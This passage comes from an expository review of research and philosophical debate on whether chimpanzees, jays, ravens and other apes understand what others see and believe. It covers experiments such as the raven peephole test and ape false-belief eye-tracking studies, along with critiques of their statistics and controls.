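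Clatterbuck notices that Hempel's dilemma also threatens the sceptics' own view of humans. Povinelli and Vonk suggest that humans evolved the ability to think about mental states on top of an older system for classifying behaviour, which chimpanzees also have. If the older system can do everything the newer ability does, it is hard to see why the newer ability would have evolved. If the newer ability does something more, some behaviour should reveal it, and researchers can look for that behaviour in apes.

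### What makes a state about seeing

Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, thinks the trouble lies in what "represent" means. People recognise cows by how they look, moo and smell, so a horse in a cow costume, splashed with manure and accompanied by recorded moos, could fool almost anyone. A sceptic might then say that people have no concept of a cow, only of something that looks, moos and smells like one. Few philosophers accept this, so any good theory of representation has to explain how a state can be about a thing and not just about the evidence for it. Sceptics about chimpanzee mind-reading have to show why their argument is better than the cow sceptic's.

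Some theories of representation make it very easy to credit animals with mind-reading. On the view that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, a chimpanzee's state is probably about seeing even if only the line of gaze ever triggers it. Lines of gaze matter to chimpanzees only because animals use their eyes to find things. Anyone who says the frog's state is about flies, although any small dark moving thing will trigger it, should find it easy to say that the chimpanzee's state is about seeing.

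Buckner expects sceptics to find this unsatisfying and offers a more demanding test, adapted from Dretske. On this test, an animal represents seeing if it is disposed to revise its cues so that they become better indicators of seeing. It should be able to learn some new signs that a rival can see something, combine them with the old ones and use them in new situations. It need not be able to learn every possible sign. On this proposal, researchers should study how a chimpanzee's cues change with experience, not just which cues it uses now.

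A sceptic could say that the revisions aim at predicting behaviour better, not at detecting seeing. The two aims usually lead to the same revisions, but not when a dominant sees the food and leaves it because it has just eaten. Suppose an animal has met a new sign of seeing only in well-fed rivals. If it is interested only in whether the rival will take the food, it should learn to discount the sign. If it tracks seeing, it should keep the sign and use it as soon as it meets a hungry rival.

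### Learning about a bucket from inside it

A more direct way around the logical problem is to make sure the animal has no behavioural rule to use. Povinelli and Vonk turned a proposal from *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) into a thought experiment. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue bucket. When it puts the red one over its head, everything goes dark, but it can see through the blue one. It then sees, for the first time, two people with these buckets over their heads, and can beg from either.

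Povinelli and Vonk require that the cue be arbitrary and that the chimpanzee has never seen anyone else act in connection with it. Evolution can't have prepared chimpanzees for the difference between red and blue buckets, and this chimpanzee knows what wearing the buckets was like but has never seen how people behave inside them. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it seems to have used its own experience to work out that this person can see it. The earlier begging experiments did not meet these conditions, because those chimpanzees had many chances to learn how people behave with their faces covered.

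Human infants have passed a similar test. Karg (2015) describes an experiment in which some infants handled opaque blindfolds and others handled trick blindfolds that they could see through. A blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, and infants who had handled the opaque kind followed her gaze less. Researchers have since tried such tests on apes and dogs. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed one.

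The test does not escape the problem completely. Andrews argues in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that it is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticisms. Lurz's recipe for showing this is to replace each mental state in the mind-reading explanation with the observable facts from which the animal would infer it. The chimpanzee could learn by wearing the buckets that the red one blocks a line of gaze and the blue one does not. It could then apply a rule it already knew, that people respond to begging when they have a line of gaze to the beggar. It would have used its own experience only to learn about the buckets.

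Lurz therefore designed a test in which relying on the line of gaze leads to the wrong prediction. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee both learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake, and the subordinate sees that the dominant ignores the orange ones. On its own, the subordinate then learns, with toys and never with bananas, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. In the test, a yellow banana lies on the subordinate's side of the red screen. A subordinate that relies on the line of gaze should leave the banana alone, since the dominant has a clear line of gaze to a yellow banana. A subordinate that thinks about how things look to others should take it, because it will look orange to the dominant.

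Buckner has a behaviour-reading explanation for this result too. While handling the toys, the subordinate could learn that a yellow thing behind the red screen invites the same actions as an orange thing in the open. It already knows that the dominant leaves orange bananas alone, so it can predict that the dominant will also leave the yellow banana behind the screen alone. No control could remove this possibility, because nobody can experience how a screen changes the look of things without also experiencing how it changes the actions they seem to invite.

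On Buckner's explanation, however, the subordinate would be using its own response to a misleading appearance to predict how a rival will respond to it. Many people would count that as understanding something about the rival's point of view, and Buckner concludes that the two sides have not agreed on what mind-reading is. Andrews suggests dropping tests of prediction and seeing whether chimpanzees look for an explanation when someone behaves strangely. Povinelli has become more pessimistic, writing in 2020 that his earlier optimism about experiments on higher-order thinking in animals needed "considerable dampening".

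### Perceiving what a rival makes possible

The opportunities for action in Buckner's explanation are what Gibson called affordances. On the direct view, affordances can explain the whole performance. Through years of living among larger chimpanzees, the subordinate has learned to perceive that it can take the fruit behind the barrier and that taking the fruit in the open will lead to a fight. It doesn't infer what the dominant sees or apply a category of behaviour to it.

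Gallagher and Hutto have developed an account like this for humans, which Borg describes as having two stages. Babies first respond to the purpose in other people's movements and the emotion in their bodies, and later learn to share attention to objects with them. Neither stage requires the child to attribute mental states. Louise Barrett, Peter Henzi and Drew Rendall argued in 2007 that researchers overestimate how much monkeys must think about one another, because they take human social life, with its talk of motives and beliefs, as the model. A monkey can get much of what it needs to know about a companion from the companion's posture, movements and position.

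Borg suspects that such skills depend on associative learning, so that we can predict only the kinds of things we have lived through. This would distinguish the affordance account from mind-reading. Call and Tomasello (2008) similarly expect behavioural rules to work only in familiar or very similar situations, whereas an animal that understands another's goal can also predict the other's behaviour in new ones. A skilled perceiver should therefore do well in a cage that resembles the situations it grew up with, and badly when it can rely only on its own experience inside a bucket.

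The affordance account fits the experiments with two visible pieces of food quite well, since the barrier, the food and the dominant's position were all part of the scene. It also explains Braeuer and colleagues' finding that the space matters, because a piece of fruit offers a safe meal only if the subordinate can reach it and get away in time. Advocates of mind-reading can explain that finding too, by suggesting that the intensity of the competition affects which strategy a chimpanzee adopts.

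The experiments about what a rival saw earlier are much harder for the account to explain, because the subordinate faced the same bags, fruit and closed door whether or not the dominant had seen the fruit being hidden. A defender can answer that perceiving takes time, and that the subordinate is still responding to an event that began when the fruit went in. Hare and colleagues suggest something similar, that the subordinate may "rewind the tape" and act as if the dominant were looking at the scene now. But the subordinate stays in its cage when this dominant watched the hiding, and goes for the fruit when another dominant has taken its place. That difference must come from something the subordinate has kept since the door closed.

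## Jays and ravens that guard their food from thieves

A subordinate chimpanzee in the food competition has to act within a minute or two, but a jay has to keep its buried food safe for hours or days. The main danger is other jays, which can remember where they saw a bird bury food and come back to take it.

According to Brecht (2017), in *A multi-facetted approach to investigating theory of mind in corvids*, scrub jays bury more of their food behind barriers, in the shade or far from the watcher when another jay is watching. If the other bird can hear them but not see them, they prefer to bury food in quiet material rather than noisy material. They do not take these precautions in front of a mirror, so the sight of a jay alone is not enough. Guarding against listeners makes sense because Eurasian jays that had listened to another jay burying food found more of it than jays that had heard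 nothing, according to a review of research on the crow family, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (Veit, Browning and colleagues, 2025).

A jay could do most of this with a learned preference for places where other birds are far away or hard to see. This behavior also fits the direct view, because the watcher is there the whole time. Jays' behavior after the watcher has gone is harder to explain.

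### Jays that had been thieves

In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let seven scrub jays bury worms in trays, three times while another jay watched from the next cage and three times in private. About three hours later each jay got its tray back in private. The jays moved a larger share of the worms to new places if they had been watched. In a second version, each jay filled one tray in front of an onlooker and another alone, then got both back together. It moved more worms from the tray it had filled in front of the onlooker. Since the onlooker was no longer there, the jay must have remembered something about how it had filled each tray.

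Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, recall that only jays that had earlier stolen other birds' buried food moved their own. They interpret this as experience projection, meaning that an animal predicts what another will do from what it has done itself.

The comparison between thieves and other jays is useful because both groups buried food in front of onlookers. But the thieves had taken food without seeing any bird bury it, so their own thefts could not have taught them that watching helps a thief. They might have learned only that birds take food from trays, and then become wary of any neighbour. A behaviour-reader could also follow the rule of moving food from any place that another bird was facing when the food was buried.

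### Which bird watched which tray

Dally, Emery and Clayton made the task harder in 2006. As Brecht describes the experiment, a jay buried food in one tray while a first bird watched, with a strip of plastic covering a second tray. The jay then buried food in the second tray while a different bird watched, with the strip covering the first tray. When the jay got both trays back, one of the two watchers was there again. The jay mostly removed the food that this watcher had seen it bury, and left the other tray alone. Digging in the other tray would have shown the watcher a hiding place it didn't know about.

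The rule "move food if another bird was facing it" fails here, because each tray had been faced by some bird. The jay needed a record of which bird had watched which tray, much as a subordinate chimpanzee does when a new dominant replaces the one that saw the fruit. Either record could be about where the other animal was facing or about what that animal knows.

The study also varied the onlooker's rank. Nine jays buried food in front of a dominant bird, in front of a subordinate one, or in private, with one tray near the neighbouring cage and another farther off. When watched, they put about three quarters of their food in the far tray. Later, when alone, they moved a larger share of their food if a dominant bird had watched than if a subordinate bird or no bird had. This food seemed to come mainly from the near tray, though there were too few birds for a statistical test.

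Ravens seem to keep track of similar information when they steal food. A raven that knows of two hiding places goes first to the one that a competitor could also see.

### Feeding a mate what she still wants

Male Eurasian jays feed their partners in the breeding season, so researchers can test whether a male takes account of what his partner wants. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but still wants others. Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues used this in a 2013 experiment. According to the University of Cambridge, they fed the female either wax moth larvae or mealworms while the male watched, then let him choose which of the two to give her. Males gave more mealworms to females that had filled up on wax moth larvae than to those that had filled up on mealworms.

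According to Discover, males that had not seen the female's first meal failed to pick the right food. If females signalled their preference while the males were choosing, the signal should have helped these males too. The successful males therefore had to use something they had seen earlier.

Ostojić, Cheke and Shaw (2016) accept that the male might only be reading the female's behaviour. She might show that she is filling up during the first meal, perhaps by losing interest in the food, and he could respond to that without attributing a desire to her. They suggest removing such signs from the experiment.

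Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2014), in *Can male Eurasian jays disengage from their own current desire*, tested nine pairs from two colonies. They also fed the males beforehand, so that a male's appetite sometimes differed from his partner's. When both birds wanted the same food, the male gave it to her. When they wanted different foods, he took some account of what she wanted but leaned towards what he wanted himself. People have the same bias when they guess what others want, which might suggest that the male starts from his own desire and adjusts it. A simpler possibility is that he finds it hard to pick up food he doesn't want, even when it is for her.

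### A simulated bird that moves food out of stress

Behaviour-reading explanations need a new rule for nearly every result. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, tried to explain several results with the single idea that stress makes jays bury more food. They tested this idea with a computer simulation of a jay.

1. While the bird buries worms, it stores a memory of each place it uses. An onlooker causes stress, and a stressed bird sometimes digs up a worm it has just buried and buries it somewhere else.
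2. These extra burials leave the bird with memories of places that no longer hold a worm.
3. Hours later, the bird searches the places it remembers most strongly. If it had an onlooker earlier, more of these places turn out to be empty.
4. Failed searches also cause stress. For each tray, the bird compares the strength of its memories of failed searches, *A*ᵤ, with the strength of its memories of successful ones, *A*ₛ:

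$$S = \frac{A_u}{A_u + A_s}$$

5. If *S* is above 0.6 when the bird finds a worm, it moves the worm to a new place.

For example, if failures have a combined strength of 7 and successes 3, *S* is 0.7 and the bird moves the worm. If both have a strength of 5, *S* is 0.5 and the bird leaves the worm. The simulated bird therefore moves more worms after an onlooker has watched it, although it has no memory of the onlooker.

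The simulation reproduced the 2001 results. To simulate the experiment on rank, the researchers made dominant onlookers more stressful than subordinate ones and gave the simulated bird a learned dislike of burying food near others. The bird moved more worms after a dominant had watched. It also moved a larger share from the near tray, because that tray held fewer worms and searches there failed more often.

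The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the model's settings to fit the real jays' behaviour. The model still shows how a bird with no idea of what others see could take precautions that look well aimed. But it does not support the direct view, since the simulated bird stores a memory of every burial and moves its food because some of those memories are wrong.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the model on eight jays. Each jay buried peanut halves in the same tray twice, once in view of another jay and once behind opaque dividers. Later that day, the jays dug up a larger share of the peanuts they had buried in view of the other bird than of those buried behind the dividers (one-tailed p = 0.031). The simulated bird assigns one stress value to a whole tray, so it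 should dig up similar shares of both sets.

The researchers pricked a cross into every peanut half for the observed session and a line into every half for the private one. A preference for crosses would have produced the same result, though such a preference seems unlikely.

In the second experiment, the researchers secretly emptied a tray in which each jay had just buried about 14 peanuts, then returned it with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. If the shock of losing food makes jays bury more, these jays should have buried more than they did when they got back a tray they had never put food in. They buried about the same number (p = 0.73). But they put a smaller share in the emptied tray, so they had apparently noticed the loss.

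This is good evidence against the claim that any stress leads to more burying, but it leaves part of the model untested. Thom and Clayton counted how many peanuts the jays buried, but not how often the jays moved each one in the first session, where the model's chain of errors begins. The modelers had predicted that real jays would move peanuts more often in front of an onlooker.

The 2006 experiment with two watchers is a bigger problem for the model, because the simulated bird does not remember who watched it. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing an onlooker again might bring back the stress the jay felt when that bird watched it, and make it move the food it buried then. For this to work, the jay would have to link each onlooker to a set of hiding places, which is most of what the mind-reading explanation requires it to remember.

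They also suggest that a caged jay might feel safe from its neighbour until it has stolen food itself and learned that trays can move from one cage to another. This would explain the difference between thieves and other jays without appealing to experience projection.

### The peephole experiment

In all the food-guarding experiments described so far, the owner saw its rival at some point, so a sceptic can say that the owner remembered where the rival was facing. The biologists Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber and the philosopher Cameron Buckner tried to rule out this explanation in an experiment with ravens, reported in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*.

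The researchers used two rooms separated by a wall with two windows. Each window had a cover with a two-centimetre peephole, which they could open or close separately. On ordinary trials, a raven had four minutes with cheese and dog food in one room while another raven was in the next. The windows were either open or covered, and the birds could hear each other in both cases. With the windows open, ravens finished burying their food sooner and returned less often to improve the hiding places. Both differences were significant in the trials before the peephole training, so the researchers used these two behaviours as their measures in the test.

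Then the researchers taught each raven about the peepholes. A person in the next room called the raven by name and showed it cheese through the open hole. When the raven looked through, the person hid the cheese in the sand, then opened the door and let the raven search for it. To pass, the raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. Nine of the ten ravens passed. The tenth, Rufus, seemed afraid of the holes and dropped out. The researchers closed the hole after each session, so no raven ever looked through it from the room where rivals would be.

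In the test, both windows were covered, one peephole was open, and the next room was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played a raven's call just before the owner got its food, wingbeats about 30 seconds later, and another call in the second minute. Each raven had two such trials, mixed in with ordinary ones.

| Comparison | Time to finish burying food | Return visits to improve a hiding place |
|---|---|---|
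| Peephole against covered windows | Shorter (p = 0.012) | Fewer (p = 0.024) |
| Peephole against open windows | No significant difference (p = 0.08) | No significant difference (p = 0.94) |

With nine birds, 0.012 is the smallest p-value this test can give after the researchers' correction for three comparisons. So all nine ravens must have finished sooner when the peephole was open than when the windows were covered.

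The researchers also concluded that the ravens treated the open peephole like an open window, but the data support this less well. A test on nine birds can easily miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two conditions are the same. For the time to finish, the correction tripled the p-value to 0.08. The uncorrected value would be about 0.03, which many researchers would count as a difference. The ravens clearly responded to the open peephole, but perhaps less strongly than to an open window.

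The ravens also didn't exploit the peephole's limited view. A rival looking through it could see only part of the room, so a raven that understood this could have hidden its food in the rest. On average, the ravens buried 1.78 pieces in the visible area and 2.78 outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.297). Bugnyar and colleagues suggest that ravens need to see a rival to use barriers well, and they doubt whether all adult humans would think of the viewing angle.

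Emery and Clayton admire the experiment but suspect that the ravens might have been reacting to an odd situation. They object that the researchers chose their measures after the fact, and that finishing quickly is not a typical way of protecting food. The holes were low enough that a raven might have looked through and seen an empty room. They propose putting the holes higher, or playing the sounds sometimes from beside the hole and sometimes from the back of the room. Bugnyar and colleagues had already argued that the ravens were not generally wary, because they went back to look at their food about as often in every condition. The ravens only cut down on touching it, which could show a rival where it was.

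This answers only part of the worry, because the recorded calls were always played with a peephole open, and the covered-window trials used a live raven. Playing the recording with both peepholes closed would have shown whether the open peephole mattered or the recording alone was enough.

### Whether a clear line is enough

In the peephole experiment, a raven could not have seen where its rival was facing. Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, argue that it still had all it needed to predict the danger without thinking about seeing. Povinelli is one of the authors. They reconstruct the raven's reasoning roughly like this:

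1. I can hear a raven in the next room.
2. From some positions in that room, a clear line runs through the open hole to this spot.
3. The raven could be in one of those positions.
4. So I should go back to my food less often.

This is the logical problem again. The mind-reading explanation needs the same first three steps and adds only that a raven in one of those positions might see the food, know where it is and steal it. Kuznar and colleagues compare the raven to a gazelle that hears a tiger growl in a thicket. The gazelle can represent the tiger as being there without seeing it. The peephole experiment therefore replaced the sight of a rival with the sound of one, but kept the clear line.

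Lenin's *Can Ravens Think Abstract Thoughts?* reports a similar objection from Lurz. As in the bucket test, the ravens might have learned only that the hole gives a line of gaze into the next room. Looking at something is not the same as seeing it, since a person can face a white rabbit in the snow without noticing it. Lurz also suggested that the ravens might have responded to the raven sounds heard in both the open-window and peephole trials. This is less convincing, since they also heard ravens when the windows were covered and did not hurry then.

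Bugnyar and colleagues rely partly on Whiten's idea of an intervening variable, since very different situations affected two separate behaviours in the same way. They also note that the ravens had learned a new sign that a rival might be able to see them, which is close to what Buckner's test for representing seeing requires. Kuznar and colleagues can reply that the ravens had only learned a new sign of a clear line of sight.

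Bugnyar and colleagues also consider a more modest possibility from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly. An animal might keep track of which objects another animal has "encountered", meaning roughly which ones have been in the other's field of view, without any idea of what it is like to see them. The ravens would also have to keep track of encounters that might be happening out of their sight.

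Kuznar and colleagues seem right that the experiment doesn't show that ravens think about seeing. But even on their account, a raven represents a rival it cannot see, where that rival might be standing, and possible lines from there to its food.

They also mention that the researchers tested only ravens that had passed the peephole training, so nobody can tell whether the training was necessary. If untrained ravens also hurried when they heard a rival beside an open hole, experience of looking through the hole would not explain the hurrying. The 2001 experiment on jays did include such a comparison, between thieves and birds that had never stolen.

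### A rival that is only heard

On van Woerkum-Rooker's account, ravens do not go through these steps. A young raven with meat in its beak has to concentrate fully on burying it. With practice, it can do this largely by feel and look around while it works. It also learns that pretending to bury something, or walking a few metres away, changes what a watching bird does. Van Woerkum-Rooker objects that other accounts focus on what the raven infers at a single moment, when a real raven moves, notices how its rival responds and moves again.

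This fits a raven that can see its rival, the case van Woerkum-Rooker describes. In the peephole experiment, there was no rival to respond to the raven's movements. The account can still cover part of what happened, because sounds are also information in the surroundings. The raven could hear the calls and see the open hole while it buried its food, so it didn't have to remember an absent onlooker, as the jays in the 2001 experiment did hours later. A follower of Gibson could say that the raven perceived the room as exposed.

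It is harder to explain how the raven came to perceive the room that way. Van Woerkum-Rooker thinks animals learn to notice more in the situations they practise, but in training these ravens had used the peephole only to find cheese, with a person on the other side. Before the test, they had never buried food near an open peephole or lost food to a bird that had looked through one. The account does not explain how they could use what they had learned as searchers to guard their food when they were the possible victims.

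The direct view better explains why the ravens did not hide food out of sight of the hole. If ravens learn to use cover by watching how rivals respond, they should be poor at it when there is no rival to watch. A raven that could work out what others see from a given place should have done better.

The jays that moved their food when they were alone are a bigger difficulty for van Woerkum-Rooker. In Thom and Clayton's first experiment, the jays had buried both sets of peanuts in the same tray on the same day, and no rival was present when they dug them up. A jay could not tell from the layout of the tray which peanuts the other bird had watched it bury.

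### Five experiments that found little

Two studies suggested that Eurasian jays guard their food according to what a watching jay can see and what it wants. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers* (2014), jays buried a larger share of their food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was present than when they were alone. Ostojić and colleagues reported in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies* (2017) that jays preferred to bury whichever food the watcher had already eaten its fill of, and so was less likely to steal.

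The jays in the 2017 study did this even when they had not seen the watcher eat, so they were probably responding to how it behaved while they were burying food. Brecht looked for such cues in the behaviour of watching jays. The watching jays tended to pay more attention when a person buried food they still wanted, but their behaviour showed no clear change in a second experiment, where another jay buried the food.

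In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar, Clayton and colleagues (2021) tested whether jays could combine the two kinds of information. They found no sign of this in two experiments, so they ran three more to check whether the earlier results held up. The table gives the median share of food the jays buried in the place, or of the kind, named in the second column. Each comparison includes seven birds.

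| Experiment | What the jays chose | When guarding would call for more of it | When it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food out of the watcher's view | 17% (watcher still wanted the food) | 50% (watcher was full of it) |
| 2 | Peanuts, behind a clear barrier | 33% (watcher was full of peanuts) | 50% (watcher was full of macadamias) |
| 3 | Food out of the watcher's view | 71% (watcher present) | 54% (jay alone) |
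| 4 | The same, as a full repeat of the 2014 study | 50% (watcher present) | 44% (jay alone) |
| 5 | Peanuts, with no barrier | 12% (watcher was full of peanuts) | 25% (watcher was full of macadamias) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and three of the five were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Experiment 5 also included trials with a clear barrier, where the small difference was in the predicted direction but was not significant either.

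Amodio and colleagues do not conclude that Eurasian jays ignore watchers. With seven birds and one or two trials per condition, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The original studies were about as small, though, and small published studies tend to exaggerate effects. Many of the birds had also taken part in the earlier studies and were now about five years older. They may have learned that nobody steals their food in the laboratory. *Caching at a distance*, an experiment on the same species, gave each jay only one trial per condition because jays change where they bury food after recovering it just once.

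Zeiträg and Jacobs (2021), in *The elusive perspective of a food thief*, add that some jays kept their food and buried it later in their home aviary. A jay that can do this has less reason to protect food in the test cage, but the same would have been true in the original studies.

The 2021 results seriously weaken the claim that Eurasian jays choose where and what to bury based on what a watcher sees or wants. They apply less directly to the finding that scrub jays move their food later, which Thom and Clayton replicated in 2013. Amodio and colleagues did not repeat the mate-feeding experiment or the ravens' peephole test. The peephole test included only nine birds, and it needs repeating for the same reasons.

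Brecht also found no sign that Eurasian jays take account of a watcher's false belief. A watching jay first saw two trays, one under a clear lid. An experimenter then removed the lid behind a curtain, so the owner could use both trays while the watcher presumably still thought one was closed. An owner that understood this should have preferred the tray the watcher thought was closed, but the owners showed no greater preference for it with a watcher present than without one.

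In another of Brecht's experiments, scrub jays did not protect their food from a video of a jay facing them. The jays may not have taken the video for a rival, and a later paper on using video with these birds is titled *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*. The jays did take longer to approach food when a live person faced them than when the person had turned away.

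## Apes and dogs tested on what others see and believe

Every raven in the peephole experiment had already looked through a peephole, so we can't tell whether that experience mattered. A better test gives two groups of animals different experiences with the same kind of object, then shows both groups the same scene. If the groups expect different things of a person in that scene, the difference must come from their own experience with the object. Researchers have tried this test with apes and a similar one with dogs.

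### Masks and lids

Povinelli's group tried a version of the bucket experiment with opaque and see-through visors, but the chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person who could see. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, then adapted the blindfold test that infants had passed. For eight minutes, an experimenter repeatedly held a mask between a chimpanzee's eyes and a toy or piece of fruit. One kind of mask was opaque. The other looked the same against a dark surface, but the chimpanzee could see through it. The experimenter then held a mask to her own face and turned towards a toy on her left or right.

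Chimpanzees that had found the mask opaque should have followed her gaze less, but the 25 animals behaved the same either way. They looked to the correct side on about 60 per cent of trials and to the wrong side on about 33 per cent. In an earlier study, chimpanzees had followed a person's gaze about 60 per cent of the time when she looked through a window and about 30 per cent when she faced an opaque barrier. Karg and colleagues suspect that glancing takes a chimpanzee so little effort that it follows a turned head without working out what the person can see.

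They therefore gave 18 chimpanzees a task in which being seen could lose them food. The experimenter sat behind two boxes with banana inside, and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reach in. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid made of black fly screen. While the lids were propped open, the chimpanzee could see through the screen. Once they were closed, both lids looked opaque from its side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen.

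The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, or 13 to 14 trials out of 24, compared with 12 for guessing. The difference from chance was significant (p = 0.036), but only ten of the 18 chose the opaque box more than half the time. They did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent, although that version should have been easier. They also did not improve over the trials, which counts against the idea that they learned from the rewards.

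The control was incomplete. On some trials the experimenter left the room, and the chimpanzees then showed no preference, but those trials offered only the opaque and transparent lids. The chimpanzees might have avoided the fly screen even with nobody watching. The result is therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees use their own experience to judge what someone else can see.

### A person looking into a mirror

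Lurz had complained that a direct line of gaze could explain most results on what chimpanzees know about seeing. *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (Lurz, Krachun and colleagues, 2018) used a mirror to separate seeing from a direct line of gaze. A person with her back to a chimpanzee can see it in a mirror, although no straight line runs from her eyes to the animal. The chimpanzees made significantly more visual gestures when the experimenter could see them than when she could not, even when she was facing away.

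Brooklyn College's *Can Animals Read Minds?* lists four conditions: the experimenter faced the chimpanzee, she looked at it in a mirror, the mirror was turned away, or there was only a picture of a face. She could see the chimpanzee only in the first two. Lurz's explanation is that chimpanzees know from experience that a mirror shows them what is behind them, and assume it does the same for people.

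This excludes the rule "gesture when a straight line runs from her eyes to me". But a sceptic can propose another, that the chimpanzee might gesture whenever a live face points towards it, reflected or not. If the experimenter could see the chimpanzee's eyes in the mirror, the chimpanzee could also see hers. The picture of a face was not enough to prompt gesturing, but a picture does not blink or move, so that result does not rule out the sceptic's explanation.

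### Where a mistaken person will search

People form beliefs from what they see, and those beliefs can be false. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the standard test of whether children understand this. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child must say where Sally will think it is. Children usually pass only after the age of four. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* notes that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had shown no reliable sign of passing similar tests in which they had to make a choice.

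Infants seem to do better when researchers only record where they look. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, used this method with apes, which sipped juice and watched short films while a camera tracked their eyes. The films showed a fight between a man and someone in a King Kong suit, to hold the apes' attention. In one film Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes.

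Two earlier scenes showed the man searching wherever he had seen Kong or the stone disappear. In the test scene, Kong or the stone moved to the second hiding place and then left altogether. The man was away when it left, so he came back with a false belief. He then approached or reached toward a point midway between the two places, and the film stopped before he chose one.

The test scene had two versions. In the first, the man also saw the move to the second place, so he should search there. In the second, he missed the move, so he should search the first place. The table shows how many apes looked first where he should search, out of those that looked at either place.

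| Film | Man saw the move | Man missed the move | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong in a haystack | 10 of 14 | 10 of 16 | 20 of 30 |
| Stone in a box | 8 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 17 of 22 |

The haystack result alone was not significant (p = 0.098), but the box result was (p = 0.016). The combined result for the 29 apes that saw both films was stronger (p = 0.001). An ape that looked wherever the object had been last would pass the first version and fail the second, but the apes did about equally well on both. Krupenye and colleagues also argue that the apes did more than recognise that the man was ignorant, because they looked at one particular place.

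### Attention instead of belief

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that general effects of attention and memory, which she calls submentalizing, might explain such looks. Borg describes an example with people, who are slower to count the dots in a picture of a room if a figure in the picture faces only some of them. Heyes found the same delay when an arrow replaced the figure, so the delay need not come from people automatically working out what the figure sees. In the ape films, the man's movements might similarly have made one hiding place more noticeable or interfered with the apes' memory of where the object went.

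The natural control is to replace the characters with inanimate objects. If movement and timing explain where the apes looked, the apes should look at the same place as before. Krupenye, Kano and others ran an inanimate version in 2017 and concluded that submentalizing could not explain the original result. They had also checked that the apes watched the object each time it moved, because Heyes had suggested that infants in a similar test might have missed a move.

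An inanimate control cannot show that the apes aren't following a rule about people, though. They might expect anyone to search for a thing where he last saw it, without understanding that he believes it is there. Krupenye and colleagues accept that the results of every test of this kind could be explained this way.

### The same method in humans

Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, welcomed the result as showing that apes pass the test when researchers treat them like infants. The comparison has since become less reassuring because attempts to repeat the original infant experiment with human infants and adults have had mixed results. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues summarised these attempts in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). Overall, the version in which the person sees the move replicated, but the version in which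 the person misses it did not.

Some teams found that people did worse than chance on the second version. Both findings would make sense if people simply looked at the last place the object had been, which is the correct answer only in the first version. The human evidence for this method was therefore much weaker by 2019 than it had seemed in 2007, when the first infant study appeared.

The apes also passed the harder version, so the failure in humans does not show that the ape result is wrong. Kano and colleagues suggest that humans may be more likely than apes to keep their eyes fixed on one spot, and that dramatic films hold attention better. But most of the apes in the 2019 experiment had also taken part in the 2016 one, and the two teams overlapped, so the result will not be well replicated until other researchers get it with other apes.

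### A barrier that looks the same to everyone

The 2019 experiment combined the false-belief film with the test of whether apes use their own experience. This was meant to address the objection that apes might just follow a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Kano and colleagues tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans). They used two white cloth barriers on wheels that looked identical from a distance, but one was opaque and the other was see-through from close up. Each ape spent about five minutes in front of one barrier while an experimenter moved objects and food behind it, and got a short reminder on the day of the test.

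All the apes then watched the same film. Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while the man watched, and the man went behind the barrier with his legs showing underneath. Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came out and reached midway between the boxes for six seconds. If he couldn't see through the barrier, he should have expected the object to be in the first box. If he could, he knew that it was gone, and the apes had no reason to expect him to reach for either box.

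The researchers scored each ape by the time it looked at the first box, *T*, and at the other box, *D*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{T - D}{T + D}$$

An ape that looked at the first box for 1.5 seconds and the other for 0.5 seconds would score 0.5, and one with no preference would score 0. The apes that had found the barrier opaque scored significantly above 0 (p = 0.019), while those that had seen through it did not (p = 0.42). The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033).

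Of the 47 apes, 17 looked at neither box during the reach, so the evidence is thinner than a sample of 47 would normally provide. The apes' first looks, the main result in 2016, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46). Correcting for the use of two measures would raise the p-value for looking time from 0.033 to 0.066. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has also given more consistent results in human studies. They first tested some apes with black barriers, but dropped these because one chimpanzee was afraid and the see-through version was hard to see through. The change was sensible, but they made it during the study.

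### What a behaviour rule would have to say

The table compares what different explanations predict for the two groups.

| Explanation | Barrier found opaque | Barrier found see-through |
|---|---|---|
| The man's movements draw attention to a box | Same pattern in both groups | Same pattern in both groups |
| People search where they last faced a thing with nothing opaque-looking in the way | First box | First box |
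| People search where a clear line last ran from their eyes to the thing, allowing for what this barrier lets through | First box | Neither box |
| The man believes what he has seen | First box | Neither box |

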